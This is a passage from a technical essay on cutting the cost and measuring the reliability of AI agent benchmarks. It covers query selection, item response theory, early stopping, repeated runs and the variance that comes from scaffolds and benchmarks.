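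|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.21 | 21 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.21 | 21 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter keeps queries 2, 3 and 4. They are 60% of the queries but account for 67 of the 76 separations, or 88%. Five new agents then take the test:

| New agent | Queries passed | Score on all five | Score on queries 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 60% | 67% |
| B | 1, 2 | 40% | 33% |
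| C | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 80% | 100% |
| D | all five | 100% | 100% |
| E | 2, 3 | 40% | 67% |

Agent A beats agent B on both versions, by a wider margin on the short one. But the short version gives D the same score as C, although D is the first agent to solve query 5. It also gives E the same score as A, although E failed a query that nearly every past agent passed.

Item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing, leads to the same p(1 − p). In the simplest model, which Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, apply to agents, each agent has an ability θ and each query a difficulty β, and the chance of success is

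p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β))

A query is informative about ability if a small change in θ changes p a lot compared with the noise in one result. The slope of p is p(1 − p), and the variance of one result is also p(1 − p). Fisher information, the usual measure, is the squared slope divided by the variance:

I(θ) = (p(1 − p))² / (p(1 − p)) = p(1 − p)

The standard error of an agent's estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from the queries. Twenty-five queries that an agent has a 50% chance of passing give about as much information as 69 queries with a 10% chance. A query with a 30% or 70% chance gives 84% as much information as one with a 50% chance.

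The p in this formula is the chance that the agent under test passes the query, whereas the filter uses the pass rate among past agents. These can differ considerably for a strong agent. If an agent's ability is 2 units above average, it passes 88% of the time on a query that the average agent passes half the time, and that query provides only 0.11 units of information about it. A query that the average agent passes 12% of the time would provide 0.25. The filter is therefore best for ranking agents in the middle of the table, and comparing the leading agents requires harder queries.

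More detailed models add a discrimination parameter α, which measures how strongly success depends on ability, and the information becomes α²p(1 − p). A query that half the agents pass by luck has an α near zero and is nearly useless for ranking, but the difficulty filter still keeps it.

### How well the ranking survived

Ndzomga always chose the queries using some agents' results and tested the choice on others, holding out one agent at a time, all agents with a given scaffold, or agents submitted later. Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) is 1 when the short and full versions order the agents identically and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The study has results for two of HAL's three web benchmarks, excluding AssistantBench, which doesn't provide clean pass-or-fail results.

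| | Online Mind2Web | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Queries kept | 95 of 300 | 82 of 165 |
| Past agents | 22 | 32 |
| Rank correlation, one agent left out | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Rank correlation, new scaffold | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Rank correlation, later agents | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Average for random subsets of similar size | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Median saving per agent | $189 | $70 |

The filter clearly beats the average random subset on Online Mind2Web, but on GAIA its advantage, averaged over all the tests, is only 0.008. Ndzomga calls random selection unusable because its worst result on Online Mind2Web was 0.54. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since the worst of hundreds of random draws will look bad next to the worst of a handful of filter results.

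The correlations are also higher than they would be with fresh runs, because the same attempts count in both scores. Even if all 22 agents were equally good and differed only by luck, their scores on a random 95 of the 300 queries would correlate at about √(95/300) = 0.56 with their scores on all 300. Comparing the short version with a second full run would avoid this, but most HAL agents ran only once.

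Even when the correlation is high, many pairs of agents can be in the wrong order. With new scaffolds, the best selection method for each benchmark had an average Kendall's τ of 0.80, so 90% of pairs were in the right order. Among 22 agents, that would leave about 23 of the 231 pairs reversed, most of them probably agents with close scores. The top six agents on Online Mind2Web are within four points of one another, so neither the filtered set nor the full benchmark can reliably order them.

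Scores were harder to predict than rankings. Ndzomga predicted each agent's full score from its results on the chosen queries and measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. With the best method for each benchmark, R² averaged 0.90 when one agent was left out and 0.65 when one scaffold was left out. On Online Mind2Web, R² was negative for new scaffolds, so the average score would have been a better guess. If a new scaffold improves every model by a similar amount, the order stays the same but predictions based on the old scaffolds are all too low.

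R² also fell to 0.54 when Ndzomga held out a random fifth of the agents, although these were the same kinds of agents as the rest. Part of the decline may therefore come from testing only a few agents at a time (about four on Online Mind2Web).

Ndzomga argues that most people need rankings, and that absolute scores are misleading anyway because queries are unrepresentative and grading is faulty. This is a good defence for someone choosing between models, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether an agent can do a job at all. Faulty grading can also change a ranking if it affects some agents more than others.

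### Why static tests shrink much further

In static tests, where a model answers each question without using tools, researchers have made far larger cuts. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, reduced MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from about 14,000 questions to 100, a factor of 140. They had results for 395 models and used three quarters of them to make the selection:

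1. They fitted an item response model, which estimated how hard each question was and which abilities it required.
2. They sorted the questions into 100 groups of similar ones and kept the most typical question from each.
3. To estimate a new model's score, they weighted each kept question by the size of its group, and combined the result with the item response model's predictions for the questions left out.

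The estimates were off by about two points on average. Unlike the filter, this method keeps easy and hard questions, because its purpose is to reproduce the score.

Much of the saving comes from MMLU's size. At a score of 50%, a random sample of 400 questions would also be off by two points on average, so random sampling alone allows a 35-fold cut. Careful selection accounts for the remaining factor of four. Online Mind2Web has only 300 queries, so a 140-fold cut would leave two.

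Agent benchmarks also have fewer past results to learn from. The HAL benchmarks in the study had between 13 and 38 agents each, and an agent's success depends on its scaffold as well as its model. On Online Mind2Web, the average correlation between agents' results on two queries was only 0.03, partly because single attempts are noisy, so results on one query barely help predict results on another.

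Even for static tests, the savings depend on new models resembling old ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with 50 questions per model. When the new models resembled the old ones, drawing questions at random and fitting a regression to past results gave 37% less error than a plain average. Most methods did no better than the plain average when the new models were stronger than the old ones. Maia Polo and colleagues found that their method still worked on the most recent quarter of their models, but they warned that a rapid rise in ability could cause errors. The two results are compatible if those recent models were only modestly better than the earlier ones.

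### What the filter throws away

The filter mostly removes hard queries. In Ndzomga's comparison, keeping the easiest queries worked nearly as well, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 on Online Mind2Web, compared with 0.92 for the filter. Queries that almost every past agent failed add more noise than information to a ranking of those agents, but a much better agent would first stand out on those queries.

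Hard queries also tend to cost more. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) reports that on HAL's coding benchmark, a 50-task version of SWE-bench, tasks that fewer than 30% of agents solved cost $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for middling ones. Estimating the whole benchmark's cost from the middling tasks alone underestimated it by 20.4%. The filter also saves more on this benchmark than Ndzomga reports, because Ndzomga calculated the savings as if all queries cost the same.

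Dropping the easy queries also removes most checks on basic competence. An agent that can no longer fill in a simple form may lose few points on the middling queries, but a user would notice at once. A small fixed set of easy queries, reported separately, would catch such failures at little cost.

Topics can disappear too, because the rule ignores subject and website. Online Mind2Web covers 136 sites with 300 queries. Cutting it to 95 queries removes at least 41 sites, and would remove about 60 if the 95 were chosen at random.

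Some other selection methods avoid this. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) cuts a coding benchmark from 350 tasks to 80 by taking ten from each group of programming languages, with fixed numbers of easy, middling and hard tasks. For computer-use agents, *cua-speedrun* (2026) chooses tasks so that the spread of agents' scores matches the spread on the full benchmark. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* selects five tasks for each of eight skills, which requires 17% of the runs in a full evaluation. The average τ was 0.94, against 0.88 for random subsets balanced the same way. That 83% reduction is larger than any the filter achieved, so the filter's 70% isn't a general limit for agents.

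For someone who only wants to find a good agent, it may be cheaper to drop agents than queries. Srinivasan and Menzies replayed HAL's results using successive halving, which tries every agent on a few queries, drops the worse half, and spends the remaining money on the better half. The goal was to choose, at least 80% of the time, an affordable agent that was indistinguishable on the benchmark from the best affordable one. On GAIA this cost about $1,170 with successive halving and $4,170 with their version of the filter. But the simulation assumed evaluators knew each attempt's cost in advance, and without that knowledge another adaptive method was cheapest on GAIA.

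### Old pass rates and missing ones

As agents improve, middling queries become easy. On the ability scale of the simple model, the 30–70% range is about 1.7 units wide. If every agent improves by that much, the pass rate on the hardest query in the set rises from 30% to 70%, and the rates on all the others end up above 70%. The best BrowseComp score rose from 51.5% in 2025 to 91.2% by September 2026. If we treat all its questions as equally hard, the best agent's ability rose by about 2.3 units, enough to make a set chosen in 2025 too easy for comparing the leading agents.

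The first eight agents tested on *Odysseys* solved so few of its 109 hard queries that at most 12 can have reached a 30% pass rate, so the filter would have discarded at least 97. Within months, agents with terminal scaffolds were solving most of them. Without the hard group, GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 in the same scaffold would have shrunk from 21 queries to four, too few to be significant.

Ndzomga's test with later agents doesn't fully measure this ageing, because Ndzomga reselected the queries each time an agent arrived. For practical use, Ndzomga recommends keeping the set fixed, running the full benchmark occasionally, and reselecting only if the rank correlation drops below 0.75. At that threshold, roughly one pair of agents in five would be in the wrong order. If new agents attempt only the chosen queries, a discarded query that has become useful will go unnoticed until the next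 full run.

A new benchmark has no pass rates. Ndzomga suggests running five to ten full evaluations for a first selection and about 15 for a stable one. Five seem too few, because a query with a true pass rate of 50% would fall outside the range 37% of the time, compared with 11% for ten evaluations. If the HAL team had chosen its Online Mind2Web queries after 15 agents, the filter would have applied to only the last seven agents and saved about $1,300 of the $9,900 the team spent. Ndzomga advises against the filter when few agents are expected or when fewer than 10% of queries are middling even after widening the range. On SciCode, a science coding benchmark, only four of 65 tasks qualified.

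Predicting difficulty before any agent runs would solve the problem, but current predictions are too weak. Krsteski and Meyer tested this on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, some of them for web navigation. A language model wrote out its reasoning about each task, and the predictor used, among other things, how uncertain smaller models were when reading that text. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.40 when the predictor had learned from other tasks in the same benchmark and 0.23 when it had not. If difficulty follows a bell curve and the correlation is 0.23, about 41% of the queries predicted to be in the middle 40% by difficulty would actually be there, compared with 40% of queries chosen at random. *Agent psychometrics* (2026), which studies coding benchmarks, likewise offers only a coarse first estimate for a benchmark without results.

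### Stopping attempts early

Another way to save money is to keep every query but stop an attempt once its outcome seems clear. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained two small classifiers on the records of past agents, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. After each step, the classifiers assess the attempt so far, including repeated actions, error messages and test results. If either classifier's confidence is high enough, the software stops the attempt and records the predicted result. The classifiers run in under a millisecond, so they add almost nothing to the cost.

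They tested the method on agents that it had not seen in training:

| Benchmark | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average error in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 26% | 33% | 1.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, new model | 25% | 43% | 2.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, new scaffold | 18% | 29% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 23% | 44% | 0.9 points |

Input falls more than steps because the last steps of an attempt resend the longest history. Rank correlations with the full results were between 0.96 and 0.99. The savings are slightly overstated because Shi and colleagues chose the confidence thresholds after seeing these results. A lower threshold on SWE-bench Verified saved 63% of steps but raised the average error to 4.1 points.

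The errors also vary between agents: one Terminal-Bench agent lost 4.6 points, more than the gap between many adjacent agents on a leaderboard. Predictions of failure were right at least about 85% of the time at every threshold, but predictions of success were right only 61% to 77% of the time on Terminal-Bench with a new scaffold. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend the method for comparing versions during development and full runs for published scores. The method also needs past attempts, so it can't help with a new benchmark.

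Shi and colleagues didn't test EarlyEval on web browsing. Long web tasks could be difficult for it, because an agent may gather material for most of the attempt and write its document only at the end. On *Odysseys*, 64 of Claude Opus 4.6's 200 attempts succeeded only after step 100, while Qwen3.5-9B solved no more hard queries after that step. A classifier trained on agents like Qwen might predict failure for any attempt still running at step 100, and stop those 64 before they finished.

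## Repeated runs and different scaffolds: when more queries stop helping

A team that has saved money on queries can spend it on more attempts at each one or on testing its models in more scaffolds. The better choice depends on where most of the uncertainty comes from and what the team wants to claim.

### Ten runs of the same coding agents

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured run-to-run noise in coding agents. It tested three open models, each in two scaffolds, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Each model-scaffold pair ran at its usual temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, and again at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely word. Each of the twelve configurations attempted every task ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

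The best and worst of a configuration's ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The standard deviation of a run's score was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Temperature 0 didn't remove the noise, because the hardware and software that run a model still introduce tiny numerical differences, and one changed word can change everything after it. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

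The range of 2.2 to 6.0 points partly reflects the number of runs, since the gap between the best and worst runs tends to widen as runs are added. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run, two runs would differ by about 1.7 points on average, and by more than 4.2 points only 5% of the time.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs it takes to detect a gain:

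runs per agent = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of one run's score and Δ is the true gain. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. With σ = 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 2 × (2.8 × 1.5/2)² = 8.8 runs per agent, which rounds up to 9, and a 1-point gain takes 36.

These numbers are for a fixed set of 500 tasks. Nine runs can show that one agent is better on those tasks, but they don't reduce the error from sampling the tasks. A smaller benchmark would also need more runs. With the same noise per task, a run on 100 tasks would have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and detecting a 2-point gain would take 45 runs. Both designs need about 4,500 attempts per agent.

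### How noisy are web agents?

Mustahsan and colleagues studied agents that search the web, mostly with 64 attempts per question. They report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in single results that comes from differences between queries:

ICC = between-query variance / (between-query variance + within-query variance)

An ICC of 1 means that an agent always gets the same result on a given query, and 0.5 means that the two variances are equal.

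Other studies don't report the ICC, but it can be estimated from their published results. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) tested an agent three times on the 812 tasks of WebArena, a benchmark built on copies of websites. The agent passed 54.8% of tasks on average, 65.4% at least once and 43.3% every time. With three attempts, the within-query variance is a third of the gap between the last two figures, or 0.074. The total variance is 0.548 × 0.452 = 0.248, which leaves 0.174 between queries and gives an ICC of 0.70. For OpenAI Deep Research on Mind2Web 2, only a range for the ICC can be calculated, because the share of queries solved all three times isn't published.

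| Agent and queries | Average success | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search, easiest GAIA questions | 62.3% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 with search, hardest GAIA questions | 44.2% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o with search, hardest GAIA questions | 6.6% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 with search, 50 FRAMES questions | 77.3% | 0.50 |
| o4-mini deep research, all GAIA questions | 40.0% | 0.62 |
| WebArena agent | 54.8% | 0.70 |
| OpenAI Deep Research, Mind2Web 2 | 28% | 0.4 to 0.7 |

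FRAMES tests whether an agent can combine facts from several documents. In most of these cases, differences between queries account for at least half of the variance, so assuming equal variances is somewhat cautious. But there is little evidence from long tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues limited each query to 120 seconds, far less than the half hour a 100-step attempt can take, and only the Mind2Web 2 result comes from long research queries.

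An agent that nearly always fails can have a low ICC even if its total score is stable, because its results have little variance of any kind. Mustahsan and colleagues call GPT-4o's single-run results on the hardest questions "essentially unreliable" because 70% of the variance is run-to-run noise. But GPT-4o's within-query variance on those questions was about 0.04, less than half of GPT-5's 0.09, so its total score would vary less between runs than GPT-5's.

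Total scores can be stable across runs even when scores on single queries vary. *PersonaTrail* (2026) repeated its tests on live websites three times at temperature 0, and the standard deviation of the scores was at most 1.4 points. Its full set has up to 2,524 queries, which helps average out the noise. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense task in its first run and 0.10 in its third. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) also found that total scores were stable over three runs of WebArena while results on individual tasks varied. With WebArena's within-query variance, the score from one run of 100 queries would have a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

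Time limits probably add to the noise between runs. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 5 to 20 minutes for each of four scientific tasks and ran every configuration five times. In 42% of configurations, only some of the five runs submitted an answer in time. The share was 18% for a set of astronomy questions and 72% for predicting how RNA molecules fold. Long web attempts often end at a step cap, which likely has a similar effect.

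### How many repeats to buy

With R attempts at each of N queries, a score has the variance given earlier:

variance = (between-query variance + within-query variance/R) / N

Suppose a query costs w to author, and one attempt at it by every agent, including grading, costs c. A budget B then pays for N = B/(w + Rc) queries. Writing b for the between-query variance and v for the within-query variance, and substituting for N,

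variance = (b + v/R) × (w + Rc)/B = (bw + vc + bcR + vw/R)/B

Only the last two terms depend on R. Their sum is smallest where bc = vw/R², which gives

R = √((w/c) × (v/b))

The more a query costs to write relative to running it, the more times it is worth running. If writing a query costs $600, one attempt at it by all the agents costs $20, and the variances are equal, the best R is √30, or about 5.5. The next table shows what $70,000 buys at these prices for agents that score 50%.

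| Attempts per query | Queries | 95% margin, one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | ±9.3 |
| 2 | 109 | ±8.1 |
| 3 | 106 | ±7.8 |
| 5 | 100 | ±7.6 |
| 10 | 87 | ±7.8 |
| 20 | 70 | ±8.5 |

Any number of attempts from three to ten is nearly as good as the best number, so a rough guess at the variances is enough. Most of the gain comes from the second and third attempts. With the variances from WebArena, the best number of attempts falls to 3.6.

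Testing more agents raises c, which makes repeats less worthwhile. In DRBench Pro, building a case cost about $11, and running and judging all 16 agents on it cost about $12. With equal variances, the best number of attempts at those costs is one, which is what the benchmark's budget covered.

When the queries already exist, w is zero and the formula gives R = 0, so the best feasible choice is one attempt per query. Mustahsan and colleagues explain why by fixing the total number of attempts, N × R. The variance is then

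b/N + v/(N × R)

The second term is the same however the attempts are divided, and the first term is smallest when every attempt goes to a new query. In their example, which has 400 attempts and a between-query variance five times the within-query variance, making 4 attempts at each of 100 queries gives a standard error 68% lower than making 40 attempts at each of 10. Making one attempt at each of 400 queries would reduce the remaining standard error by almost half.

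This advice applies to the BrowseComp subset of 185 questions. Its designers averaged three runs for their main results, or 555 attempts per version of the agent. At a score of 50%, with equal variance between questions and between runs of the same question, this gives a margin of ±5.9 points. One attempt at each of 555 questions would have cost about the same and given ±4.2.

Comparing two agents requires more repeats of each query than measuring one. Running both agents on the same queries removes much of the between-query variance from the gap in their scores, but the run-to-run noise of the two agents adds up. With WebArena's variances and a correlation of 0.5 between the agents' single-run results, the gap has a between-query variance of about 0.10 and a within-query variance of 0.15. At the same prices, the best number of attempts rises from 3.6 to 6.6.

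These figures also show the limit of Bjarnason and colleagues' nine runs. With a between-query variance of 0.10 for the gap, even unlimited repeats on 500 queries would leave a margin of ±2.8 points for claims about similar queries, so a 2-point gain could still come from the choice of queries. (Two versions of one agent would probably have a smaller margin, because they are more alike.)

Some questions can only be answered by running the same tasks repeatedly. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks. Training clearly raised its average success rate, for example by 14.5 points on banking support. But the share of tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed, which suggests that training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. Running thousands of tasks once each would not have shown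 this.

A team also needs a few repeats to measure how noisy its agents are. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If the five outcomes always agreed, one run per task would give the exact five-run score, but one run can't show whether they agree. The paper therefore sets aside part of the budget for repeats on some tasks. For a new web benchmark, three attempts at each query by one or two cheap agents would give a reasonable first estimate of the noise.

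### When the scaffold sets the limit

So far, the agent has been a fixed combination of model and scaffold. But many leaderboard readers want to know which model is better, and may plan to use it in their own scaffold. More queries help less with that question because every new query runs in the same few scaffolds.

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, treats both problems the same way. As *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains, it estimates how far scores from one set of conditions would hold under others that are equally acceptable. The researcher first chooses what to compare, such as models, and then identifies which conditions could have been different, such as queries and scaffolds.

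Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied it to 22 agent benchmarks. Their main results come from HAL's nine, with 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. (They count the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.) For ranking models on one benchmark with N queries and S scaffolds, their formula is

reliability = M / (M + MQ/N + MS/S + E/(N × S))

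- M is the variance of the models' average ability across queries and scaffolds, which is the signal.
- MQ is the model-by-query variance, which is large if some models are unusually good at particular queries.
- MS is the model-by-scaffold variance, which is large if some models suit particular scaffolds.
- E is the residual variance, which includes run-to-run noise.

The result ranges from 0, when the scores contain only error that could change the ranking, to 1, when they contain none. The formula leaves out query difficulty because a hard query is hard for every model. For the same reason, it leaves out the benefit of a scaffold that helps all models equally. Hardy and colleagues measure ability as the logarithm of the odds of success, and on that scale E is always π²/3, or about 3.29.

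For an invented example, take M = 1, MQ = 2 and MS = 0.5. With 30 queries and two scaffolds,

reliability = 1/(1 + 2/30 + 0.5/2 + 3.29/60) = 0.73

| Queries | Scaffolds | Attempts per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 60 | 0.73 |
| 300 | 2 | 600 | 0.79 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.80 |
| 30 | 4 | 120 | 0.82 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 0.92 |

Using ten times as many queries raises reliability by only 0.06. With two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.80, because extra queries don't reduce MS/S. Thirty queries in four scaffolds give higher reliability than any number of queries in two.

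Hardy and colleagues found much lower ceilings on HAL's web benchmarks. The table includes two of the other benchmarks for comparison: τ-bench Airline, which tests customer service, and CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers.

| Benchmark | Queries | Ranking fixed systems | Ranking models | Ranking models with unlimited queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
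| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |

Across all nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed model–scaffold systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. Unlimited queries would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.097, with the largest gain on τ-bench Airline.

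Reliability compares the error with the spread of scores across all systems, so a benchmark that clearly separates strong systems from weak ones gets a high figure even if its top systems are tied. Despite the high figures for systems, 300 queries may therefore not be enough to rank the top systems on Online Mind2Web.

HAL's scores show why the model ranking is weak. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 42.3% to 36.7% in the SeeAct scaffold but lost by 32.0% to 40.0% in Browser-Use. More queries would make the estimate of each lead more precise, but they wouldn't settle which model is better in general. The ceiling of 0.153 implies that the model-by-scaffold variance on this benchmark is about 5.5 times the variance between models.

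The published model figures fit the formula only if S = 1, so they describe a ranking from a single scaffold, even though the data include two or three scaffolds per benchmark. Using both scaffolds for Online Mind2Web would raise that benchmark's figure to about 0.26, which is still low.

All these estimates are uncertain. Hardy and colleagues also calculate how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models. For Online Mind2Web, which has only 13 models and two scaffolds, the estimate is 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577), so the two rankings might be unrelated or might agree fairly well. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which applies the same theory to benchmarks graded by a language model, points out that tens of thousands of results can give a precise estimate of the error while the estimate of the signal still depends on the few systems tested.

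The figures are also low because the models are similar in ability. If the spread of ability among the Online Mind2Web models were twice as wide, the ceiling would rise from 0.15 to about 0.42 without any change to the benchmark. Hardy and colleagues make the same point, and present the ceiling as a fact about current leaderboards and leading models. Someone choosing between a strong model and a weak one can rely on these rankings more than the figures suggest.

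Scaffolds also differ in which queries they help with. The nine-benchmark analysis found an 84% probability that success on a query depended more on its match with the scaffold than with the model. A new scaffold may therefore solve different queries without raising the total. This affects the middling-query filter described earlier, since past pass rates partly depend on which scaffolds people used.

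The instructions an agent gets can matter as much as the scaffold. Wiedmann and colleagues varied the information given to the agent, along with its reasoning, checking, time limit and model, and found that information had the largest effect, ahead of model size. Most benchmarks fix one set of instructions, so they can't show how much their rankings depend on those instructions.

Whether this counts as error depends on the reader. A company that will deploy Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use is buying the combination, including how well the two work together, so it should spend its money on more queries. A laboratory that reports which model browses best would gain more from a second and third scaffold than from another hundred queries. Each added scaffold requires a full evaluation, but no new queries have to be written.

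### Spreading a budget over several benchmarks

A model may also do unusually well on one benchmark because of the benchmark's sites, answer format or grader. Adding more queries from that benchmark does not remove this advantage, but splitting the queries over several benchmarks averages it out.

Hardy and colleagues estimate that the reliability of a general model ranking rises from about 0.44 to 0.75 when the same number of queries is spread over nine benchmarks instead of coming from one. Their pooled estimates show where the gain comes from:

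| Source of variance | Estimate | Effect with one benchmark | Effect with nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (the signal) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Model by benchmark | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Model by scaffold | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Model by benchmark by scaffold | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

With one scaffold and unlimited queries, these give 0.61/1.31 = 0.46 for one benchmark and 0.61/0.80 = 0.76 for nine, close to the published figures. Most of the remaining error comes from the scaffold.

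When the budget is spread across several benchmarks, each one needs few queries. Hardy and colleagues drew random queries from each of the nine benchmarks, ranked the models by their average score, and compared that ranking with the one from all the data. They repeated this 500 times for each sample size.

| Queries per benchmark | Queries in all | Average rank correlation (Spearman) | Same model in first place | Cost saved |
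|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 0.790 | 64% | 94% |
| 15 | 135 | 0.932 | 83% | 82% |
| 30 | 270 | 0.976 | 99% | 63% |

The set has 15 queries per benchmark, 135 in all, so it is about as large as Mind2Web 2. Even at a correlation of 0.932, models moved by an average of four places in the ranking of 54, and about one in ten pairs of models changed order.

Reused attempts probably inflate the agreement, as they did for the middling-query filter, and 15 queries are nearly half of AssistantBench's 33. A larger problem is that only nine of the 54 models ran on all nine benchmarks, so a model's average depends partly on how hard its benchmarks were. Running on SciCode, for example, where every model scored below 10%, lowers a model's average. Each model's set of benchmarks is the same in every subsample, which keeps the ranking stable whether or not it reflects ability. Repeating the analysis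 with only the nine models that ran on all nine benchmarks would remove this effect.

The gain from spreading also assumes that the benchmarks are about equally informative and cost nothing extra to set up, but each has its own software, accounts and graders. The nine also differ in how informative they are, since removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered the pooled reliability more than removing any other benchmark. An analysis of 13 benchmarks in a separate collection, Harbor-Index, showed the same general pattern as HAL, but with very few tasks per benchmark.

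Huang's replays of finished benchmarks suggest that 15 queries are too few for narrower decisions. Determining whether one agent led by at least 10 points took 90% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified and 35% on SWE-bench Lite. A few queries from each of many benchmarks can give a rough overall ranking but not show which agent is better on any one benchmark.

There is also evidence that the choice of benchmark can matter more than the scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models on four safety benchmarks in four scaffolds and attributed 59% of the variance to how well particular models did on particular benchmarks. The reliability of the combined ranking was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, and was projected to rise to 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds. The interval is too wide for a firm conclusion, but it shows that four benchmarks provide little information about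 general rankings, however many questions they contain.

For web agents, the relevant variety is in the kinds of web work. HAL's nine benchmarks include programming contests and airline customer service, so a ranking across all of them measures more than web browsing. The model rankings on its three web benchmarks don't agree well. Kendall's τ is 0.49 between GAIA and AssistantBench, 0.03 between GAIA and Online Mind2Web, and −0.06 between AssistantBench and Online Mind2Web. Some of this disagreement is noise, especially since AssistantBench has only 33 queries, and some comes from the different scaffolds. But a team that wants to rank models for web work in general would learn more from 100 queries on each of three web benchmarks, run in the same two or three scaffolds, than from 300 on one of them.
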